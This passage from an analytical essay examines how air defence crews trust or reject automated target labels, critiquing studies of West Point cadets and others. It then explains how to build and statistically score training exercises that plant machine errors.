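The published rates therefore show that cadets followed bad advice less often, but not whether they also refused more good advice. They might have been better at telling good advice from bad, or just more reluctant to change their minds. That reluctance would be dangerous in a crew whose computer was usually right.

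Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected that identification. The official inquiry doesn't support that account, because Aegis never labelled the aircraft civilian.

### Whether training made the difference

West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this and other military training may explain the results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), omits this caveat. Nobody tested the cadets before their training or randomly assigned some to go without it, so other differences between the groups could have produced the same gap.

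The most obvious explanation for the gap is skill at the task. The public averaged 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system, even if the advice later turns out to be wrong. Cadets, who were right 77% of the time, had better grounds for keeping their own answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill, since a person who guessed every time would have about a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

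The cadets had also passed a selective admissions process and chosen a career in which they might use such systems. More of them had studied science or engineering (59%, against 36% of the public), and more were men (72%, against 43%). They received a small amount of course credit for taking part. Fewer than half of those invited did so, and the sample may therefore over-represent people interested in the subject.

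The surveys also took place at different times. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay matters little because the average person still knows little about AI. That may be true of the average adult, but is less convincing for university students under 26.

Random assignment of cadets to different AI courses would deal with most of these objections. For now, the study is weak evidence for West Point's training and even weaker evidence about other soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

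### AI literacy and a little knowledge

AI literacy, a general understanding of what AI is and how people use it, could also explain the cadets' results. Horowitz and Kahn had proposed that people who know nothing about AI tend to reject its advice, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a shallow grasp of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

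The researchers tested the theory on all 9,000 adults. They scored each person from 0 to 1 on an index that combined a short quiz, exposure to news and education about AI, and experience of programming and using AI applications. They then estimated how often people at each level changed their answers after AI advice. The rate rose from 20% at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the top.

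Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the AI was often right. People in the middle may have switched more because they trusted bad advice, used good advice, or both. Some results suggest that knowledge helped people use good advice. When the algorithm suggested a correction to a wrong answer, accuracy among participants who had done badly in practice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

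The fall in switching at the highest scores is also uncertain. Nobody scored above about 0.9, where the published coefficients imply a switching rate of about 19%, much the same as at the lowest scores. The 16% figure appears to describe a hypothetical person with a perfect score. Estimates of the score at which switching peaks differ too. The simple averages peak near the typical score of about 0.2, but the coefficients put the peak at about 0.42, and more than three-quarters of the sample scored below that.

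West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the index. That score is past the peak in the simple averages, so the cadets should have been better calibrated, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But it is almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve, which implies that they should have switched more than most people. Once the researchers controlled for which group people belonged to, AI background had no detectable effect on whether they followed wrong advice.

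If the theory is right, a short introductory course could make sceptical crews too trusting. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one moment, so their results do not show what happens when the same person learns more. Their quiz also tested general facts, such as whether machine learning is a type of AI, so a Patriot operator could answer every question correctly without knowing when the radar's computer misclassifies aircraft as missiles. The soldiers who ranked automation bias low among the dangers ranked poor knowledge of their own system highest.

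### Other military samples

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports algorithm aversion in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a system that recommends targets for strikes. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, as Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The gap was widest when many civilians might be hurt, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

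The researchers found no automation bias, but they compared approval rates for recommendations from an AI and from an intelligence officer. People could trust the AI less than the officer and still approve too many bad targets from both. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. To test whether explanations help a crew catch errors, an experimenter would have to attach them to both right and wrong recommendations and compare how often people approved each.

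The result may not carry over to air defence. An officer who doubts a recommended target can often postpone the strike, but a crew that hesitates over a real missile may lose the site it defends. Fear of harming civilians could lead the officer and the crew to make different errors.

Senior American officers also have reservations about AI in lethal roles. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. It used a conjoint experiment, which varied several features of hypothetical AI systems at once. The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, and operated under some human control and international oversight. The survey covered strategic decisions and measured stated trust, which the Berlin experiments showed to be a poor guide to how carefully people check.

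Researchers in an Australian project observed how participants behaved in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that people working with an AI system may give its information no weight. They may be busy or already certain, and do not necessarily distrust the system. An instructor who saw only the final decision could not tell which reason applied.

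### What a survey leaves out

The strength of these experiments is that they randomly assigned participants to receive advice from an AI or a person, so a difference between the two conditions probably reflects the source of the advice.

But the surveys leave out much of what makes errors hard to catch in a control station. Although the West Point task had a time limit, it took a median of 12 minutes. Participants worked alone, had one aircraft to look at, and knew that advice was coming, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Kahn and colleagues point out that this design cannot detect omission errors, because no participant had to notice a threat that the AI had failed to mention.

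Tiredness can change judgement in ways that a short survey won't detect. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searching for undersea threats with automatic cues became more confident in their false alarms when they were tired. A crew that felt surer of its mistakes late in a watch would have less reason to ask for a second opinion.

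Participants also knew the adviser only from a one-sentence description, so even if a survey finds little automation bias, officers could show much more after months of working with a reliable adviser.

### Classifiers learned from data

How an adviser works also affects what crews need to know about it. Patriot and Aegis have traditionally relied on rules that engineers wrote. ARI, an American policy group that wants Congress to regulate military AI, contrasts such systems with machine learning, in which a computer derives its own way of classifying objects from many examples. Engineers can usually trace an error in a rule-based system to a particular rule, but they may be able to show that a learned classifier fails in certain conditions without being able to explain why.

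Errors tend to be more common when conditions differ from those in the training data. ARI gives the example of a system trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. An air defence classifier could have similar trouble with a new drone, an unfamiliar kind of jamming or an aircraft carrying unusual equipment.

The classifier may also attach a high probability to the wrong label. Suppose engineers train one on fighters, transports and missiles. Many classifiers calculate a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with this formula:

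probability of a class = e<sup>score of that class</sup> ÷ sum of e<sup>score</sup> over all classes

A new type of drone scores 6 as a missile, 2 as a fighter and 1 as a transport. The formula turns these scores into probabilities that must add up to 100%, and gives "missile" 98%. Because "drone" is not among the choices, the figure means only that the object resembles a missile more than it resembles a fighter or a transport. An operator who reads it as a 98% chance of being right would be badly misled, and a display designed to flag uncertain labels might not flag this one.

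ARI is arguing for legislation and somewhat overstates the contrast with older systems. Patriot's rules also produced a definite but wrong label for the British Tornado in 2003. For instructors, the main difference is how widely a lesson applies. An operator who knows that a fast, steep descent can trigger the anti-radiation missile label can apply that knowledge to an aircraft nobody has tested. If testers know only that a learned classifier made more errors over snow, the operator can't tell whether heavy rain will increase errors too.

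### What crews can still learn

As in the Berlin experiments, a general warning that the machine makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on samples that were 60% dark and 40% light. People who had been warned about errors misclassified 32% of these samples, while those who hadn't been warned misclassified 35%. People working without the AI misclassified only 4%. In a later phase, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was larger, with error rates of 15% and 24% respectively.

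The warning did not identify the samples on which the AI failed. Crews could receive more specific information, consistent with the idea of situation-specific trust. ARI wants suppliers to provide a model card, a standard document describing a system's training data, test results and known weaknesses. An instructor could use it to teach crews which regions, aircraft types and forms of interference the training data covered. Operators would then have a reason to check a confident label more carefully when an unfamiliar aircraft appeared. Instructors would need to update the lesson whenever engineers retrained the classifier, because its weaknesses might change.

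Skill at reading the underlying evidence also helps. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for the first ten images, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the share of images that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%. For very experienced radiologists the share fell from 82% to 46%, so even they got most of these images wrong, although they could see the whole image.

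An air defence operator who can read a track without its label should have a similar advantage. But a learned classifier may already have used the track's speed and height, and nobody may know how much weight it gave them. Engineers do know which data the classifier receives, and can tell the crew. If it receives only radar data, the crew can use a flight schedule or a report from a fighter pilot who can see the aircraft as new evidence, without understanding how the classifier reached its answer.

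## How to build and score exercises that contain machine errors

Real machine errors are too rare and too dangerous for crews to learn from them on duty, so instructors have to put errors into exercises. There they control the evidence the crew sees and can reveal afterwards what every track was. A badly built exercise can teach the wrong lesson, for instance that every odd-looking track is false.

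### The scenario-based training cycle

Hawley and colleagues describe a training cycle, adapted from Navy research, that starts with a job analysis and ends with a debrief. An invented example can illustrate the cycle. A Patriot battery defends an airfield, and a neighbouring unit's radar sometimes interferes with the battery's.

Instructors begin with a task analysis, breaking the job into parts until they reach skills that the trainees already have. To decide whether to fire at a track labelled "ballistic missile", the crew has to read the predicted impact point, notice any interference, know which other radar covers the same sky, ask its operators what they see, and pass the answer to the tactical control officer. The analysis must describe the system as crews use it now, and Hawley and colleagues warn against merely updating an old task list. They also cite a Defense Science Board complaint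 that the Army rarely did task analysis properly.

The instructors use the analysis to choose learning objectives. Here, crews should learn to reject a false missile track caused by interference, protect a friendly aircraft that does not answer IFF, and still engage a real missile that arrives during interference.

Next they script events that require those skills, because in free play the skills might never come up. *Establishing a Learning Environment for JSIMS*, by Oser, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, calls these "trigger events" and recommends several for each objective, at different levels of difficulty and different points in the exercise. The events must be believable, and the crew should not notice that an instructor has planted them, because people who spot the test may stop behaving as they would on duty.

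The instructors also write performance measures and standards before the exercise begins. A measure describes a behaviour clearly enough for an evaluator to tell whether it happened, such as "asked whether the distant radar had the track". A standard sets the acceptable level of performance, such as "within 45 seconds of the label appearing".

After the exercise, the instructors work out why the crew made a mistake. If the crew fired on the friendly aircraft, perhaps nobody checked the flight schedule, someone misread it, or the assistant read it correctly but didn't speak up. The officer may also have heard the right answer too late. More lessons on reading tracks would not help an assistant who already knew the answer.

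In the debrief, the crew learn what each track was and why each decision was good or bad, and ideally repeat the part that went wrong straight away. The instructors then store the results and revise the exercise. If no crew catches a particular error, the instructors should check whether the display showed enough evidence to catch it.

Training equipment has not always supported this cycle. In *Scenario-Based Training*, Stretton and Johnston reviewed more than 20 training systems in the 1990s. Sixteen gave instructors adequate control over running a scenario, such as pausing and replaying it, but only one formally linked training objectives to events, and none set performance goals. Instructors had to work out for themselves what a scenario was meant to teach.

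### A worked exercise

The battery's exercise lasts 90 minutes and includes about 100 correctly labelled tracks as background. The system is in semi-automatic mode against missiles, so it fires only with the crew's consent. The cues below are invented, but real instructors would take them from test data on their own system.

| | False missile, minute 20 | Friendly aircraft, minute 45 | Real missile, minute 75 |
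|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label | Ballistic missile | Hostile aircraft | Ballistic missile |
| Cues available | Interference is present; the predicted impact point keeps jumping; a distant radar sees nothing | No IFF reply, but other friendly aircraft are replying; a transport is due on this route | Interference is present; the impact point jumps for 20 seconds, then settles; the distant radar also sees the missile |
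| Checks expected | Watch the impact point, check for interference, call the distant radar | Challenge again, read the flight schedule, call the battalion | The same as for the false missile |
| Deadline | 60 seconds | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Right decision | Hold fire | Hold fire and ask for a corrected label | Engage |
| Debrief question | What would a real missile have looked like by then? | What did the missing reply tell you, and who knew the flight was due? | When could you first tell this track from the earlier one? |

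The deadlines come from the geometry of each event. Both missile tracks appear 120 seconds before predicted impact. An interceptor must launch at least 50 seconds before impact, and the crew need 10 seconds to carry out a decision, so they have 60 seconds to make it. The transport is 60 km away and approaching at 600 km/h, and the exercise rules require the crew to decide before it comes within 30 km.

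The real missile comes last because by then the crew have seen a similar warning turn out to be false. If they remember only that "interference means a false track", they will let the missile through. Instructors should change the order in later versions, or crews will learn that the last warning is always real.

The transport tests a different skill, because the crew have to get their evidence from the schedule and the battalion. Other friendly aircraft are answering, so the battery's IFF equipment probably works and the fault is more likely to be in the transport. An instructor can make the event harder by giving the schedule only to the most junior person in the cabin.

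### Warned and unbriefed faults

The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot crews to face surprises that nobody had briefed. But Hawley and colleagues also cite experiments by Wickens, Dixon and Ambinder, who found that people could manage imperfect automation if someone warned them about the nature and source of its errors. Instructors can do both by teaching the types of error beforehand without announcing when one will occur. The battery's crews would learn in class that interference can create false missiles. In their first exercises, an instructor might warn them that a false missile is coming so that they can practise the checks. Later exercises would include unbriefed faults.

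The timing of feedback involves a similar choice. An instructor who stops the exercise after the false missile can correct a mistake while the crew still remember it, but this also puts the crew on guard for the next 70 minutes. Immediate feedback therefore suits teaching sessions, but in a test feedback should wait until the end.

*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* used rare, unfamiliar or immediately hard-to-explain events to surprise pilots, and sudden, loud or threatening events to startle them. A wrong label that appears without an alarm among correct ones is surprising rather than startling. An exercise that announces every fault with an alarm would leave out the hardest part, which is noticing that something is wrong.

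### How often faults should occur

In the earlier invented example of a quiet deployment, the computer gave 50 false warnings in 10,000 tracks, or one in every 200. At that rate, exercises with 100 tracks would average one false warning for every two exercises. The worked exercise contains two false warnings, four times the realistic rate.

Crews need that extra practice, but they will also learn to expect errors. If every exercise contains a false missile, a trainee who hasn't found one after an hour knows it is still to come. She will check more carefully than she would on an ordinary night, and may reject a real missile because she thinks the false one is due.

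Instructors can reduce this problem by separating teaching from testing. Teaching sessions can contain many faults, with feedback after each. For tests, instructors can draw the number and timing of faults at random, so that many exercises have none. Exercises without faults take up simulator time, but they show whether crews override correct labels.

Real threats have to appear in both kinds of session, or a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting every warning. The real missiles also have to resemble the false ones, so that crews can't pass by rejecting anything that looks odd.

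In the worked exercise, two of the three threat warnings are false, about the same proportion as in the quiet deployment. Under heavy attack most warnings would be true, so the battery also needs exercises with many real missiles and few errors. Crews should learn from the briefing which situation they are in, as they would from an intelligence report before a real watch.

### Varied faults and reused scenarios

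Airline pilots provide the best evidence for varying the faults. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched those from training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways. Geven attributed this to drills that had given them no practice at recognising an emergency in its different forms.

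That experiment exposed a weakness in existing training but did not test a better method. Dutch researchers tested one with two groups of ten airline pilots, Inside Science reported. One group knew which control problems they would face during practice, while the other had to work them out as they occurred and practised more varied versions of each. The second group did better in a later surprise test that required the same knowledge.

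During practice, however, the second group had taken longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the two methods by practice scores would have chosen the wrong one. The experiment changed both predictability and variety, so it can't show which helped more. The pilots also took the surprise test in the same session as the practice. And they were responding to aircraft failures, which a pilot can feel through the controls, unlike a wrong label on a radar display.

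Variety also reduces the need to reuse scenarios. If Hawley and colleagues are roughly right that a scenario loses its training value after about three uses with the same group, a crew that does 20 exercises needs at least seven scenarios. Unbriefed tests have a stricter requirement, because each one needs a scenario that is new to the crew, and crews in the same battalion talk to each other.

Writing 20 scenarios from scratch would be expensive. Stretton and Johnston proposed a library of events that software could vary by changing an aircraft's approach path, starting point, type, speed or height. With three options for each of these five features, one event would have 243 versions. But many would look alike to an experienced crew, and some changes would remove the evidence the event depends on. Giving a false missile a steady impact point, for instance, would create a different and harder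 problem.

The most useful change is often to swap which targets are real and which are false. In the next version, the first missile could be real and the last one false, with the cues changed to match. A crew that relies on its memory of the earlier version will then get them wrong, so the exercise tests whether it has learned to read the cues. Instructors could also turn logged near misses into new events. Hawley and colleagues note that high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres, study near misses as signs of a weakness in the system.

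### Individual, crew and manual practice

Hawley and colleagues would train individuals first, then crews, then units at several levels of command. The worked exercise suggests a practical reason for that order, which is that it is wasteful to use the full crew's time to teach one person to read a display. An operator can learn alone what a jumping impact point means, and could judge 60 short recordings in an hour at a minute each. The whole crew sees only two missile warnings in the 90-minute exercise.

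Individual practice can't teach an assistant to interrupt an officer, or a crew to divide three checks between two people within a minute. A single cabin also can't fully practise the call to the battalion. If an instructor plays every outside unit and answers instantly, the crew will underestimate how long a real answer takes. Some exercises should include the actual outside unit, or at least delays measured on real calls.

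The Berlin students who worked manually before using the automation still accepted many wrong diagnoses, so whether trainees should start that way remains an open question. One compromise is to hide only the computer's label at first. Trainees would see a track's speed, height and path, say what they think it is, and then see the label. They would practise forming their own judgement and then deciding what to do when the label differs from it. For these disagreements to be informative, the computer would have to be right in some cases and the trainee in others.

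### Scoring the crew

Suppose three crews complete the worked exercise.

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False missile | Rejected after 48 seconds, all checks done | Rejected after 12 seconds, no checks | No decision by the deadline |
| Friendly aircraft | Rejected "hostile" after 95 seconds, all checks done | Rejected "hostile" after 20 seconds, no checks | No decision by the deadline |
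| Real missile | Engaged after 55 seconds | Rejected after 10 seconds, no checks | No decision by the deadline |
| False labels caught | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Correct labels wrongly overridden | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1, but 1 undecided |

An evaluator who counted only friendly-fire incidents would pass all three crews. Crew B caught both errors by rejecting everything. Crew C froze, and the friendly aircraft survived only because the system was in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, the system would have launched an interceptor at the false missile when the crew failed to act. Evaluators should therefore require an explicit decision on each event and count "no decision" separately.

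Speed also needs careful scoring, because Crew B was the fastest but performed worst. The score should reflect whether the crew decided correctly before the deadline and how much time they had left. Rewarding every second saved would encourage crews to skip the call to the distant radar.

Oser and colleagues distinguish outcome measures (whether the crew made the right decision) from process measures (whether they made it in the right way). To measure process, an evaluator can log which track details an operator opened, which calls the crew made and what they said. The Berlin students sometimes looked at contrary evidence without taking it in, so a log of opened displays is not enough. For each cue, the evaluator can also record whether the crew never looked, looked but said nothing, or stated the contradiction aloud.

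Written measures like these would also make evaluations more consistent. Patriot soldiers gave Drzymala and colleagues conflicting accounts of how evaluators judged situational awareness. Some said evaluators observed it directly, while others said evaluators only inferred it. In some cases, a lack of situational awareness became clear only in the after-action review.

The evaluator should also log checks on some correctly labelled tracks. A crew that checks only when an instructor seems to be watching for something will do well on the three scripted events but neglect the other tracks. Correctly labelled tracks also provide far more data, since every exercise has about 100 of them. One person can't easily keep this log while coaching a crew. The US academy for air traffic controllers solves this by having one instructor mentor the student while another carries out skill checks.

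### How many events a verdict needs

Crew A caught both false labels, but two successes are weak evidence of skill, because a crew that accepts half of all false labels would catch both a quarter of the time.

Suppose a commander wants 95% confidence that a crew accepts fewer than 5% of false labels. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of no errors in *n* independent events would be 0.95<sup>n</sup>. The commander needs enough events to bring that chance down to 5%:

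0.95<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The crew must therefore catch 59 false labels in a row. That takes about 20 exercises with three false labels in each, or 30 with two, as in the worked exercise. At the realistic rate of one false label every second exercise, it would take 118 exercises.

| False labels met, all caught | Highest acceptance rate still consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
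|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

A crew that makes a single error has to start a longer test, because a plan that allows one mistake needs 93 events. The 59-event test, which allows no mistakes, would also fail many good crews. A crew that accepted only 2% of false labels would have about a 30% chance of passing it.

The events in one exercise aren't fully independent, since a crew that catches the first false label will be more alert to the next. A common approximation is to multiply the required number of events by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of events in each exercise and r is the correlation between their results. With three events per exercise and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 59 events to about 83, which takes 28 exercises. If the commander only wants to know how crews react to a complete surprise, only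 the first false label in each exercise counts, so the test takes 59 exercises.

Showing that a crew wrongly overrides fewer than 5% of real threats takes another 59 events in which the target really is a missile. The same exercises can include both kinds of event, but a test that counted only false labels would not show how often the crew overrides real threats.

Few units could test every crew on 60 false labels. They could instead pool results from 20 crews that each face three. If the crews caught all 60, that would support the claim that their average acceptance rate is below 5%, but not that every crew's rate is. If 19 crews never accepted a false label and one accepted half of them, the average would be only 2.5%, and the weak crew would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching all three of its false labels. Pooled results can help a commander judge a training programme. For individual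 crews, evaluators have to rely more on how the crew checks the machine's labels, which is only indirect evidence of how many errors it will catch.

### Skill decay and refresher training

None of the Patriot or Aegis studies measured how quickly crews lose the ability to catch machine errors, so there is no evidence for a particular refresher interval. Israel's regular hands-on exams show that an air defence force can make refreshers compulsory, but not how often crews need them.

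Crews will probably forget some of what they learn. Oser and colleagues warn that large joint headquarters may train together less than once a year, and that people may forget what they learned in one phase of an exercise before the next begins. Hawley and colleagues argue that trainees retain material poorly when they memorise it without understanding how the system works. A crew that has learned why interference creates false tracks may therefore remember the checks for longer than one that has only memorised them.

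An army could test how soon crews need retraining. It would train many crews in the same way, assign them at random to retests after one, three or six months, and compare the share of false labels they catch. It would need about 62 independent false labels at each interval to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70% at the 5% significance level. The retests would also need to include correctly labelled real threats, because crews might start to question too many correct labels as well as forget to question wrong ones.

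Until someone does this, a battery can record when each crew last practised each objective. Stretton and Johnston wanted training software to keep this record automatically and to flag skills that fade quickly. New radar software, a move to a different theatre or a change of crew should also prompt a refresher, however recent the last one was.

### How realistic the simulator must be

Practice can be unrealistic even in a realistic simulator. The 747 pilots struggled with unfamiliar emergencies despite training in a very realistic one. The Dutch pilots benefited from varied practice even though the simulated aircraft was largely unfamiliar to them. Neither experiment compared a cheap simulator with an expensive one, so they don't show how much realism air defence crews need.

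In these exercises, it matters most that the machine's error looks realistic. Relabelling an ordinary track may make the error too easy to spot, so it would be better to feed recorded or simulated radar signals into the actual tracking software and let it make the mistake. The crew would then see the same jumps, delays and gaps that accompany the real fault.

A desktop display could be enough for learning those patterns if it shows the same information as the real console. Practising under time pressure needs more, including working radios, the real switches and the other crew members. But Hawley and colleagues cite Rasmussen's point that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, and that engineers may not know how a system will behave even under a fault they have predicted.

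### Faults that training can't fix

Before blaming a crew for missing an error, instructors can give the same recording to experts, mixed with recordings of correctly labelled tracks. The experts know that some labels are wrong and have as much time as they want. If they still can't tell which labels are wrong, the display doesn't contain the evidence, and practice won't help an ordinary crew find the errors.

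Crews probably can't detect some errors from their displays, such as a low-flying missile that never produces a track or a real target that the software has deleted as clutter. If the computer combines reports from several sensors and shows only the result, the crew can't see that one sensor disagreed. Hawley and colleagues cite Klein's warning that such filtering can stop even experts from using their skill. Training can teach crews to act on any outside warning they receive, but only a better sensor or display can show them the missing evidence.

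For other faults, the evidence exists but the crew doesn't have time to use it. In the worked exercise, watching the impact point takes 10 seconds, checking for interference 5 and calling the distant radar 25, a total of 40 of the 60 seconds available. If the track appeared 80 seconds before impact instead of 120, the crew would have only 20 seconds, too few for the radar call. Startle could also use up much of the time. In a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, the speaker, citing other researchers, said that a strong startle could impair thinking for up to 30 seconds.

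Some of these cases are borderline, and crews can make them manageable by preparing. If they keep an open line to the distant radar, the call might take only 10 seconds. If they already know there is interference, they don't need to check for it. The call and the impact point check then take 20 seconds in total, which just fits but leaves no time to wait if the operator at the other end is busy.

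If a track appears only 60 seconds before impact, the crew have no time to decide, so the commander has to decide before the watch whether the system may fire at such tracks without the crew's consent.
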